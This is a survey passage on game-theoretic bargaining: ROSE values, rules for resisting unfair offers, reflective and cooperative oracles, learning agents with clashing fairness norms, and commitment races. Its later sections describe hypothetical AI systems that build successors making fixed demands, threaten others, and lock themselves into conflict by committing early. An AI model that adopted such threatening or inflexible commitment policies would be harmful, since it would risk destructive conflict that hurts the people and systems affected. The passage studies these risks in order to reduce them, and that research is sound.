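where s is her strategy and t is his reply, and either may involve randomising. The player who moves second then makes an offer of his own. If they both do whatever gives the highest total in the whole game, which we can call M, she will still receive S1 and he will keep the rest. S2 is the corresponding amount when player 2 moves first. Averaged over the coin toss, the players get

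R1 = ½(M + S1 − S2) and R2 = ½(M + S2 − S1).

In the hot-dog example, if seller 1 moves first, she commits to the beach. Seller 2 would make 100 dollars at the beach and only 80 at the airport, but their combined earnings are higher if he goes to the airport, so she pays him 20 to go there and keeps 80. He then proposes the plan worth 240, in which he has the beach to himself, and offers her the same 80, which leaves him with 160. If seller 2 moves first, he commits to the beach and pays her 10 dollars to go to the airport, which leaves her with 50 and him with 190. On average across the two orders, seller 1 gets 65 and seller 2 gets 175, compared with 95 and 145 under the CoCo value.

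Now suppose seller 1 has a button that destroys 100 dollars of seller 2's money whenever she presses it, at no cost to her. The CoCo value rises by 50 dollars for her and falls by 50 for him, to (145, 95). The ROSE value stays at (65, 175). If she commits to pressing the button, she lowers what seller 2 can make on his own by 100 dollars, so she has to pay him less, but she also lowers the total by 100 dollars. The two effects cancel, so S1 does not change. Diffractor proves more generally that the ROSE values do not change if all players can remove utility from any other player, up to some limit, without losing any themselves and alongside any other action. This holds however high the limits are.

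The ROSE value does not satisfy the axiom that extra options never hurt. In the lawn example, when both neighbours have working sprinklers, the game is symmetric and the ROSE value is (3, 3). When neighbour 2's sprinkler is broken, the ROSE value is (1, 5), so he would gain 2 units by breaking it himself, as Kalai and Kalai feared. But they also found (1, 5) the more reasonable outcome if neighbour 1 owns the lawn.

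Diffractor has proved that, in the simple case where one player can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only Pareto optimal rule that ignores duplicate options and free options to destroy utility, gives each player at least what they could secure alone, and never penalises the player who can act for having more options. Diffractor does not have an equally convincing proof for games in which both players can act.

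With more than two players, computing each group's worth by the ROSE method and then taking Shapley values can leave a player with far less than it could secure alone. Diffractor's example is a house shared by several people and a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. If the bomb counts as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, it can secure 0 on its own, but its Shapley value is close to −1, because nearly every group it joins takes on the cost of preventing the explosion. A player in that position would refuse to take part, and the house would blow up. Diffractor's final definition therefore puts individual players in a random order and lets each extract a surplus from those who come later. This guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone.

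### Tests of the ROSE value

One objection to the ROSE value is that an honest baker would never make a real profit. In the example, a baker named Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. Because he has no use for it, Alice needs to pay him only a cent, however much she wants it, whereas the CoCo value would split what the loaf is worth to her equally between them. Bob could phone her before he buys a dollar's worth of ingredients, but then she would pay him only 1.01 dollars. If she has a 50 per cent chance of wanting the loaf, she could agree to pay 2.02 dollars when she does, which comes to the same amount on average.

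The result depends on what counts as a move. Diffractor also applies the ROSE value to haggling, where either side can propose a price or walk away. If the seller values an object at 5 dollars and the buyer values it at 13, the price is 9. Bob and Alice would also split the value of the loaf equally if each could name a price and refuse all others. But when Bob refuses to hand over a loaf he would otherwise throw away, he is threatening to destroy something Alice wants. It is hard to find a rule that ignores such threats but still lets sellers like Bob bargain.

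Without payments, the ROSE method uses the same imaginary currency as before. In a bargaining problem, the disagreement point then matters only insofar as it limits how much each player can demand. In the division problem, player 1 can demand 10 and player 2 can demand 5 whether disagreement means (0, 0) or (0, −4), so the threat has no effect:

| Solution | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (0, −4) |
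|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 5) | (7, 3) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 3.33) | (7.37, 2.63) |
| ROSE | (7.5, 2.5) | (7.5, 2.5) |

Player 2 gets 2.5 under the ROSE solution, which is less than he would get by giving in to the threat under the Nash solution. The ROSE solution here is the average of player 1's favourite agreement, (10, 0), and player 2's, (5, 5). Diffractor shows that in bargaining problems, a ROSE solution is always at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite agreement. The Nash solution does not have this property, and in the division problem player 1 would rather toss the coin.

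Some bargaining problems have more than one ROSE solution. Suppose the players can reach (10, 0), (8, 8), (0, 10) and any lottery between these. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both (8, 8), which seems the obvious choice. But (8, 8), (8.75, 5) and (5, 8.75) are all ROSE solutions, because the exchange rate between the players' utilities varies along the Pareto frontier. Each player would prefer a different one. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which solution to use, and repeat this as often as necessary. Each round should narrow their disagreement, but Diffractor has not proved that the process works. A reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from making threats in these later rounds as well.

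The most serious weakness, which Diffractor points out, is that the ROSE value does not fully resist threats that depend on the other player's response. The theorem covers only options that do the same damage whatever the other player does. Suppose seller 1 can go to the beach and ruin seller 2's business there, but can't do the same at the airport. He would now make nothing at the beach, so his best reply is to go to the airport and make 80 dollars. She no longer has to pay him 20 to go there, so S1 rises from 80 to 100. Her ROSE value rises from 65 to 75, and his falls from 175 to 165.

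Seller 1 thus gains 10 dollars, compared with 35 under the CoCo value. Making the sabotage more destructive would not bring her any more, because S1 can never exceed the most she could make in the original game without being paid, which is 100 dollars. If seller 2 learns to sabotage her in the same way, S2 rises from 190 to 200 and the values become (70, 170), the average of the best each could demand by moving first. A seller can still gain from threats of this kind under the ROSE value, but the gain depends on how much the threatener could get out of them, and no longer on how much they would hurt the other seller. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably resists conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

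## Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two players may fail to agree because they use different bargaining solutions, even if each solution is sensible. In the division problem, player 1 might think the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fair, which gives her about 6.67 units and player 2 about 3.33. Player 2 might prefer the Nash solution, which gives each player 5. If neither gives way, both get 0. But if player 2 always gives way, other players have a reason to adopt whatever idea of fairness gives him the least.

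### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposes a rule that avoids both results. In his example, two players who can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma four times. Each gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose player 1 finds that if she cooperates in every round, player 2's program will cooperate in three and defect in one, giving her 9 and him 14. The deal is Pareto optimal and better for her than mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks she should obviously refuse it, because anyone who could see from her program that she accepts such deals would offer her nothing better.

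Player 2 may honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair and have no wish to exploit her. He may find (12, 12) as unfair as she finds his proposal. She still shouldn't accept (11, 13), because that would reward people for holding convenient beliefs about fairness. But she can safely accept (10, 11), because Player 2 then gets less than the 12 he would have had by sharing her view, so he gains nothing by disagreeing. He can accept it for the same reason, since she gets less than the 11 he thinks she deserves. Both get less than they could have, but more than 8.

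Yudkowsky's rule is to accept a deal that seems unfair only if the other player also does worse than in the deal that seems fair. Each player could prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one they consider fair and gets steadily worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet at an outcome that is better for both than mutual defection.

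A later version of the rule uses chance to make the deal worse. One player proposes a division of 10 dollars, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks that 5 dollars each is fair and the proposer keeps x dollars, where x is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/x. The proposer then averages slightly less than 5 dollars:

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average is just under | Responder's average is just under |
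|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.56 |

A responder who refused every unfair offer would discourage such offers too, but would get nothing from a proposer who made one in good faith. In the division problem, player 2 would accept player 1's demand for 6.67 just under 75 per cent of the time, so player 1 would get nearly 5 on average and player 2 nearly 2.5.

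The rule makes sense only as a policy, because the chance of refusal doesn't protect the responder unless proposers can foresee it. A CDT agent that has already received an offer of 4 dollars will accept it, since refusing would cause it to get nothing.

When a proposer keeps x of 10 dollars, the probability of acceptance has to be below 5/x because some responders may be easier to exploit. Suppose a share g of responders accept anything, and the rest accept a 6:4 split with probability 5/6. A proposer who keeps 6 dollars then averages 6g + 5(1 − g) = 5 + g, so even a few gullible responders make this offer more profitable than an even split. If the rest accept with probability 0.8 instead, the average is 4.8 + 1.2g, which is more than 5 only if g is above one-sixth. Yudkowsky argued more generally in the comments that if agents lose nothing by being unfair, a single exploitable agent gives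 everyone else a reason to adopt a more selfish idea of fairness, and they then lose a great deal when they meet one another.

Stuart Armstrong, another forum contributor, suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the four-round game, player 1 gets the 11 that player 2 thinks she deserves, and player 2 gets the 12 that she thinks he deserves. Both do better than at (10, 11), and neither can raise their own payoff by changing their view of fairness. However, player 2 would get 12 even if he said that she deserved almost nothing. One commenter objected that an agent who slightly enjoyed hurting others, or just made a mistake, could leave her with almost nothing without reducing its own payoff. Even a tiny penalty would prevent this. The commenter also thought that agents with good access to each other's decision procedures could keep shrinking the penalty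 and so approach Armstrong's result.

Yudkowsky assumed some "magical" solution to the problem of determining what is fair, and his rule covers how an agent should act once it has one. When setting the penalty, the agent must also account for what the other player can get elsewhere. A seller who thinks a price is too low might agree to sell only half as many paperclips at that price, but this doesn't hurt a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

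### Agents that predict each other

If two programs use rules like Yudkowsky's, each must predict the other's response, which depends on its own. The difficulty is clearest in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can each predict the other's choice from its source code. If player 1 chooses heads, player 2 predicts this and chooses tails. But then player 1 predicts tails and chooses tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions, so no such pair of programs can exist. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument.

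*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting some answers be random. A program can ask the oracle whether another program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

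For example, suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes would make it return 0 and a definite no would make it return 1, so both would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy its conditions for all such programs at once.

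They then use the oracle to build CDT agents. An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1 defines a program that simulates the consequences of each action and tosses a biased coin. The coin lands on 1 with probability

½[1 + u(1) − u(0)],

where u(1) and u(0) are the expected utilities of the actions. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and acts on the answer.

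In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, a win be worth 1, and a loss be worth 0. If player 2 chooses heads with probability h, player 1's coin lands on 1 with probability h. Player 1 therefore chooses heads if h is above one half and tails if it is below. Player 2 does the reverse in response to player 1's probability of heads. The only consistent answers are random ones that make both players choose heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

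In any game with finitely many players and actions, agents that use a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. Game theory usually has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, but these agents treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment. The equilibrium follows from each agent maximising its expected utility.

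No ordinary computer could serve as a reflective oracle, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings the idea closer to computation with strategies that are computable in the limit. A program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know what game they are playing.

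In the prisoner's dilemma, however, CDT agents with a reflective oracle still defect. To cooperate, agents must use the oracle's answers differently.

### Fair sets

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma uses the oracle to find out how likely the other is to cooperate, and cooperates with the same probability. Any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, as long as both use the same one. There is a reflective oracle for each of these results, so Garrabrant proposed choosing one that gives the players the best result, which he calls a cooperative oracle. As he explains in *Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, this makes dividing the gains a problem for each individual instead of the group. Each player specifies what it considers fair to itself, and the oracle then determines the outcome.

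Each player i has a fair set Fᵢ, the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those that lie in every player's fair set.

This works only if the fair sets have an outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts what a player may call fair. For every outcome r, player i must have a set fᵢ(r) of strategies that it would accept for itself, given what the others do in r. Its fair set consists of the outcomes in which its own strategy is one of these. The sets fᵢ(r) must meet three conditions, named after the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani:

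- fᵢ(r) is never empty, so the player always has some response that leaves it unexploited.
- fᵢ(r) is convex. If the player would accept two strategies, it would accept any mixture of them.
- fᵢ has a closed graph. If a series of outcomes approaches r, and a series of acceptable responses to them approaches some strategy, then that strategy is an acceptable response to r.

Suppose two players each have exactly one acceptable response to whatever the other does, and their responses change smoothly. Player 1's probability of cooperating, p, determines player 2's response q, which determines a new p. The curve of the new p against the old one starts at or above the diagonal when p is 0 and ends at or below it when p is 1, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. At that point, each player's strategy is an acceptable response to the other's. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this result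 to any finite number of players and to players who have a set of acceptable responses instead of just one.

A sudden jump in one player's response to the other could leave them with no outcome that is fair to both. Suppose player 2 copies player 1's probability of cooperating, while player 1 cooperates if player 2's probability, q, is below one half and defects otherwise. If both cooperate, player 1 should defect, but if both defect, she should cooperate. Garrabrant's conditions rule this out by requiring player 1 to accept any probability for herself when q is exactly one half, which makes p = q = ½ fair to both. A program can behave this way because the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases.

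The conditions also ensure that a Pareto optimal choice exists. The set of outcomes fair to everyone includes its boundary, so some outcomes in it are best for player 1. Among these, some are best for player 2, and so on for each remaining player. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal among the fair outcomes.

### Three pairs of players

Garrabrant gives three examples in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q.

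In the first case, each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 2 gets more when 2p − q > 2q − p, that is, when p > q. Player 1's fair set is therefore p ≤ q, and by the same reasoning player 2's is q ≤ p. Both are satisfied only when p = q, and the best such outcome is (1, 1).

In the second example, each player thinks that the other should always cooperate while it cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. This would give it 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1, but for every unit it loses, the other must get at least 0.1 less than 0.8. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome if

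0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U1).

Substituting the formulas for U1 and U2 gives p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. For player 2, the condition is q ≤ (40p + 23)/70. The outcomes that satisfy both form a kite with one corner at mutual defection. The opposite corner is the best for both players, and there p = q, so

70p = 40p + 23, and p = 23/30.

Each player gets about 0.77, compared with 1 if both always cooperated, so they keep more than three-quarters of the possible gain despite their disagreement.

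The size of the loss depends on how harshly they penalise each other. If they demanded a reduction of 0.5 for every unit lost, each would get only 0.5. With no penalty, each would get the 0.8 that the other considers its fair share, which is Armstrong's solution.

Greed leaves a player worse off against an opponent who insists on equality. If player 1 has her fair set from the first example and player 2 has his from the second, the best outcome for both is again at p = q = 23/30. Player 2 would have got 1 by asking for an equal share. A player who makes no concessions does even worse. If player 2 insists on cooperating with a probability one percentage point below player 1's, and she insists on p ≤ q, they can agree only on mutual defection.

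In the third example, player 1 again wants p ≤ q, but player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever he himself cooperates. Both players then consider every outcome with q = 1 fair. These outcomes range from (2, −1) to (1, 1), and all are Pareto optimal. Garrabrant's procedure allows any of them, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

A reader suggested continuing to apply the players' ideas of fairness to the remaining outcomes until nothing changes. The reply was that players can enforce their fair sets at first because each controls its own action. But once only Pareto optimal outcomes remain, a player may be unable to exclude one of them by changing its action alone.

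### Spectators with opposed preferences

A person who has no part in a game may still care about its result. Suppose a third player can do nothing, but wants the first two to do badly. Its utility is

U3 = −U1 − U2 = −(p + q).

If the first two players each cooperate with probability c, the three utilities are c, c and −2c. Raising c helps the first two and hurts the third, so every value of c is Pareto optimal, including 0, and the cooperative oracle could choose mutual defection. Garrabrant could not exclude players like the third, because his oracle has to work for all possible programs, and for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one.

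In *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, he solves this by tracking which players depend on which. Each player lists the players it depends on, meaning those whose actions affect its utility or its view of what is fair. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A also depends on C. The procedure starts with a group whose members depend only on one another, picks a Pareto optimal outcome for that group and fixes its actions. It then does the same for the players who depend on that group, and continues until every player's actions are fixed. The result is a stratified Pareto optimum. In the example, the first two players depend on each other but not on the spectator, so they settle on (1, 1) before the procedure considers the spectator.

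A game with infinitely many players may have no outcome that is optimal for everyone, a problem that finite games don't have. Garrabrant describes a line of players that is endless in both directions, each of whom wants to output a high probability. A player's output is fair if it is half that of the player before it, or if the player before it outputs 0. In any fair outcome, either everyone outputs 0 or some player is the first to output more than 0. In both cases, a player further back could output 1 without harming anyone before it, so no outcome is optimal for everyone. Garrabrant instead accepts outcomes that are limits of optimal ones.

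A more practical difficulty is that the definition doesn't allow for degrees of dependence between players. One reader modified the example so that the spectator must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one of the other two players and chooses which. All three players now depend on one another, so any outcome with p = q is again acceptable. The first two should surely still ignore the spectator, but under the definition they can't. Garrabrant agreed, and said that he and his colleagues had not worked out how to deal with this.

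### Who chooses the best outcome

Slepnev was very excited when he first heard about reflective oracles, but he lost interest when he realised that an oracle would need "a will of its own" to get players out of mutual defection. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he describes cooperative oracles as another solution imposed from the top down.

Garrabrant's first example supports him, because the players' programs are consistent with both p = q = 0 and p = q = 1, and nothing in either program favours the second. By contrast, FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from its code. According to a comment on Garrabrant's post, the work on fair sets grew out of an attempt to find an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and that nobody can exploit even slightly, or to prove that none exists.

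But as Garrabrant explains, the oracle can only choose among results that are already consistent with the programs, and it must predict the programs truthfully. It could not, for example, make two CDT agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Abram Demski defended reflective oracles as a natural model of agents that reason about one another, and suggested combining cooperative oracles with conventional agents, which maximise expected utility given the oracle's predictions. These agents would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would play something close to the best available Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, they would both hunt stag. This doesn't answer Slepnev's complaint, because the oracle would still choose the equilibrium.

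*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure the players could use to make the choice themselves. It divides the possible outcomes into small cells and eliminates them one by one. In each round, a random draw assigns every player some of the already eliminated cells to rule out. The players choose new strategies that rule out their assigned cells and still meet Kakutani's conditions, and they may also use these strategies to rule out the remaining cells they like least. The post proves that as long as at least two cells remain, some assignment allows a player to eliminate another cell. The last cell must be Pareto optimal, because if another cell were better for everyone, no player would have eliminated that cell first.

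The procedure is demanding, but it shows that the players don't need an oracle that already knows the best outcome. They do have to follow its rules, including one that says to rank outcomes they are indifferent between by how good they are for the others. A commenter pointed out that the procedure can miss large gains because it evaluates each cell only at its centre. Suppose the final cell gives three players (2, 2, 3) and the centre of another cell gives them (100, 100, 2.9999999). The third player would reject the second cell over a difference of one ten-millionth, even though a point near its centre gives (100, 100, 3). The post's author hoped to prove a weaker result, that no alternative would be better for every player by more than a small amount.

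### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when two companies train AI systems separately and the systems have to work together. They argue that most research on cooperation between learning agents uses games with one obvious cooperative outcome, so it misses disagreements about which outcome to choose.

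One of Stastny and colleagues' games is an asymmetric version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Suppose they get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less. Tossing a coin to decide for both of them gives an average of (3, 1.5), which is the Nash solution if disagreement gives (0, 0). Each choice follows from a reasonable welfare function, which is Stastny and colleagues' term for a rule that scores outcomes for the players as a group. Not every demand can be justified this way. For example, no impartial welfare function would favour (1, 11) over (15, 10).

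They trained agents on a repeated version of this game and on a new version of the Coin Game. In the new version, the two players can collect some coins only together, and each player can collect other coins only of their own colour. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A more equal arrangement lets the other player take some of her own coins without punishment. For comparison, they used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game.

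The agents learned by one of two methods. In the first, each agent considered how its behaviour would affect what the other learned. In the second, an agent learned one policy that maximised a chosen welfare function and another that punished the other agent, and it switched to punishment when the other agent departed from the welfare-maximising policy. The welfare function was either the total payoff or one that also penalised inequality.

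The researchers compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. They scored every pair by each welfare function used in that game, from 0 for a complete failure to cooperate to 1 for the best possible result, and kept the highest score. A pair could therefore score 1 by following either welfare function.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. In the new Coin Game, some agents mistook the other agent's attempts at a fairer division for defection and punished them.

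Stastny and colleagues then gave the second kind of agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When such an agent notices that the other is following a different welfare function, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain as a disagreement about welfare functions. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common. In both games, cooperation improved significantly even if only one of the two agents was flexible.

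However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. If player 2 will accept either principle and player 1 insists on the highest total, they always choose Bach, and player 1 gets 4 while player 2 gets 1. Both therefore have a reason to be inflexible, but if both are, they get nothing. Yudkowsky's rule offers a compromise. If player 2 thinks Stravinsky is fair, he could go along with Bach in slightly less than half the rounds and choose Stravinsky in the rest. Player 1 would then average just under 2, less than she would get by agreeing to Stravinsky. This protects player 2 from exploitation, but he would average less than 0.5, compared with 1 if he gave in. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents cannot avoid some trade-off between cooperating with a wide range of others and resisting exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026) recommends safe Pareto improvements partly because they can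 make conflict less harmful without requiring agents to agree on what is fair.

The experiments are also simple in that the second kind of agent knew the other's payoffs exactly and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable welfare functions by hand. The researchers suggest that future agents might discuss which principles to use, perhaps by debating the axioms behind different bargaining solutions.

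Language models make such discussions possible, and newer test environments include similar conflicts. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy to reward players for disarming. The paper proves that a small board where two players border the same neutral province has two efficient equilibria. Everyone disarms in both, but a different player gets the province in each. If the players cannot agree on who gets it, the outcome may be inefficient.

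Scoring such games raises the problem of fairness again. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a bargaining game and measures welfare by the sum of the two players' payoffs, and it mentions their product as a possible further analysis. In the concert game, a pair that always chose Bach would have a higher sum than a pair that tossed a coin, but a lower product.

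## Committing early or waiting for information

In the concert game, two inflexible players both get nothing, but a player who becomes inflexible first and lets the other see it gets the outcome she wants. Agents that can predict each other therefore have a reason to commit before they know much about who they will face.

### The value of moving first

In the game of Chicken, each of the two drivers can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with driver 1's written first:

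| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Driver 1 dares | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

If driver 1 throws her steering wheel out of the window and driver 2 sees her do it, he can get 1 by swerving or 0 by daring. He swerves, and she gets 3. If he had thrown his wheel away first, she would have swerved and got 1.

Suppose that either driver can do this, but neither learns whether the other has done it until it is too late. A driver who still has a wheel swerves. If the other driver commits with probability c, committing yields 3(1 − c) on average and keeping the wheel yields 2(1 − c) + c = 2 − c. These are equal when c is 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 1/2, they crash in a quarter of cases, and each expects 1.5. Both would average 2 if they always swerved, or if they used a coin toss that both could see to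 decide who swerves.

Many real cases lie in between, because the other side learns of a commitment after a delay. Suppose the news takes an hour to arrive, and each driver plans to commit at a random moment within ten hours unless she hears that the other has done so. They crash if the two moments fall within an hour of each other, which happens 19 per cent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.62. If one driver instead commits at the very start while the other keeps to the original plan, she crashes only 10 per cent of the time and averages 2.7, so each has a reason to commit earlier. But if both choose their random moments from the first two hours, they crash 75 per cent of the time and each averages only 0.5.

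The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example with the same structure. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may build such a successor before learning that the other has too, and no division can then satisfy both demands.

### Races in the order of thought

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this difficulty is much more general. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and themselves give in to credible threats. Each wants to commit before the others, so they tend to commit before they know enough to do it well.

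Whether an agent commits early depends on how much it has worked out about the others when it settles its policy, not on clock time. In a game of Chicken, an undecided agent that predicts another will dare does best to swerve, even if the other agent is far away or does not exist yet. An agent that thinks for a long time discovers more of these commitments and adapts to them, while one that stops thinking early leaves the adapting to everyone who can predict it. Agents therefore have an incentive to think less.

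Even defensive commitments can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can change its own code, and that reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes. Another reader points out that a commitment has no effect on someone who refuses to observe it. If driver 2 wears a blindfold, driver 1 gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel. Kokotajlo considers the blindfold a commitment too, because it binds the driver to act on what he already believes.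 Two drivers who guess wrongly about each other's precautions can still crash.

### Refusing to reward the winner

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. If another player locked in a demand for 6 of 10 dollars, Yudkowsky would still apply his rule for unfair offers, no matter how early that player had committed. The player would then average slightly less than the 5 dollars that a fair demand would have earned. Similarly, in Chicken, a driver who faces a committed opponent can dare slightly more than a third of the time. The opponent then averages slightly less than 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is what mutual swerving would have given him.

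This removes the profit from committing first, but it does nothing about opponents who have already committed. Against such an opponent, a driver who follows the rule averages just under 2/3, when swerving would have given her 1. In 1984, Derek Parfit described an extreme case in which two people share an island and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, which ends his slavery because the master can see the change. Then the master forgets and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. A defender of UDT would deny that acting on it is irrational, for the same reason that a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

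But the other player may have reasoned the same way, concluding that compromise would reduce his bargaining power and adopting a strict rule of his own. Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless decision theory with Demski, described one such rule, in which the other player inspects her idea of fairness and treats her worse the further it is from his, so that she would gain by adopting his. Each player's rule appeals to that player because it gives the other good incentives.

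Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently capable agents would not play a game that rewards whoever reasons one level higher, and that they could refuse opponents who tried. Soto objected that refusing hurts both sides. He also asked why most capable agents should share Yudkowsky's view of which incentives to avoid, since that view is itself an idea of fairness.

Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be that rational.

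Kokotajlo did see one reason for optimism, which is that bullying stops being worthwhile when enough others resist it. Suppose a fraction r of drivers always dare against a committed opponent, while the rest swerve, and that everyone swerves against a driver who has not committed. Committing then yields 3(1 − r) and not committing yields 2, so committing is better only if fewer than a third of drivers resist. An agent that must commit before studying the population cannot know whether enough drivers resist.

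### Whether updateless agents escape

An agent that follows UDT already acts as if it had committed before learning anything, so UDT may seem to end the race to commit first. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent never needs to avoid information, since it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but thought that the agent faces the same problem when it chooses its policy, because it must decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns about others.

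Suppose driver 1 faces an opponent who can predict her policy. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, she never crashes, but he will foresee this and dare, which leaves her with 1. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, she gets 3 against an opponent who responds to incentives, because he swerves, but 0 against one who dares regardless. If she assigns probability c to the second kind of opponent, always daring is better when 3(1 − c) > 1, that is, when c < 2/3.

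Depending on information thus lets an agent respond well but also lets others exploit that agent, and according to Soto no rule can determine how much dependence to allow without relying on prior beliefs. Updateless agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, and so may agents with the same priors. If two updateless drivers each think there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other would dare regardless, both expect a payoff of 2.7 from always daring, so both dare and they crash. Neither will reconsider on learning what the other is like, because both decided beforehand to ignore that information.

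Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on all the facts, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent has still fixed its policy in advance. The same dilemma applies to calculation, as Dai's digit-of-pi example showed, because thinking about an opponent's incentives can reveal what the opponent will do. One reader proposed that agents be updateless about observations but always use the results of their own calculations, so that thinking never puts them at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that one can cleanly separate observation from calculation, and pointed out that agents that did not follow this rule could exploit one that did.

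Soto thought it unlikely that most far superhuman AI systems would easily reach Pareto optimal agreements without falling into commitment races. He distinguished tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that get harder as the players improve, such as beating a copy of oneself. He placed bargaining closer to the second kind, because better reasoning helps agents find reliable ways to cooperate but also helps each of them find ways to get a little more. Better reasoning could still help cooperation more, in which case the problem would shrink as agents improved.

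### Revising the prior

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of a relevant possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish this from being uncertain about a possibility the agent has thought of. A prior assigns no probability to a hypothesis the agent has not conceived, so the policy that looks best may be badly wrong. A closed-minded agent keeps to that policy even after such a hypothesis occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of everything it can think of now, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior.

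Their example is a version of Chicken with a harsher penalty for crashing. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare. She has considered only predictors that respond to her policy in their own interest, so she resolves always to dare. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare no matter what.

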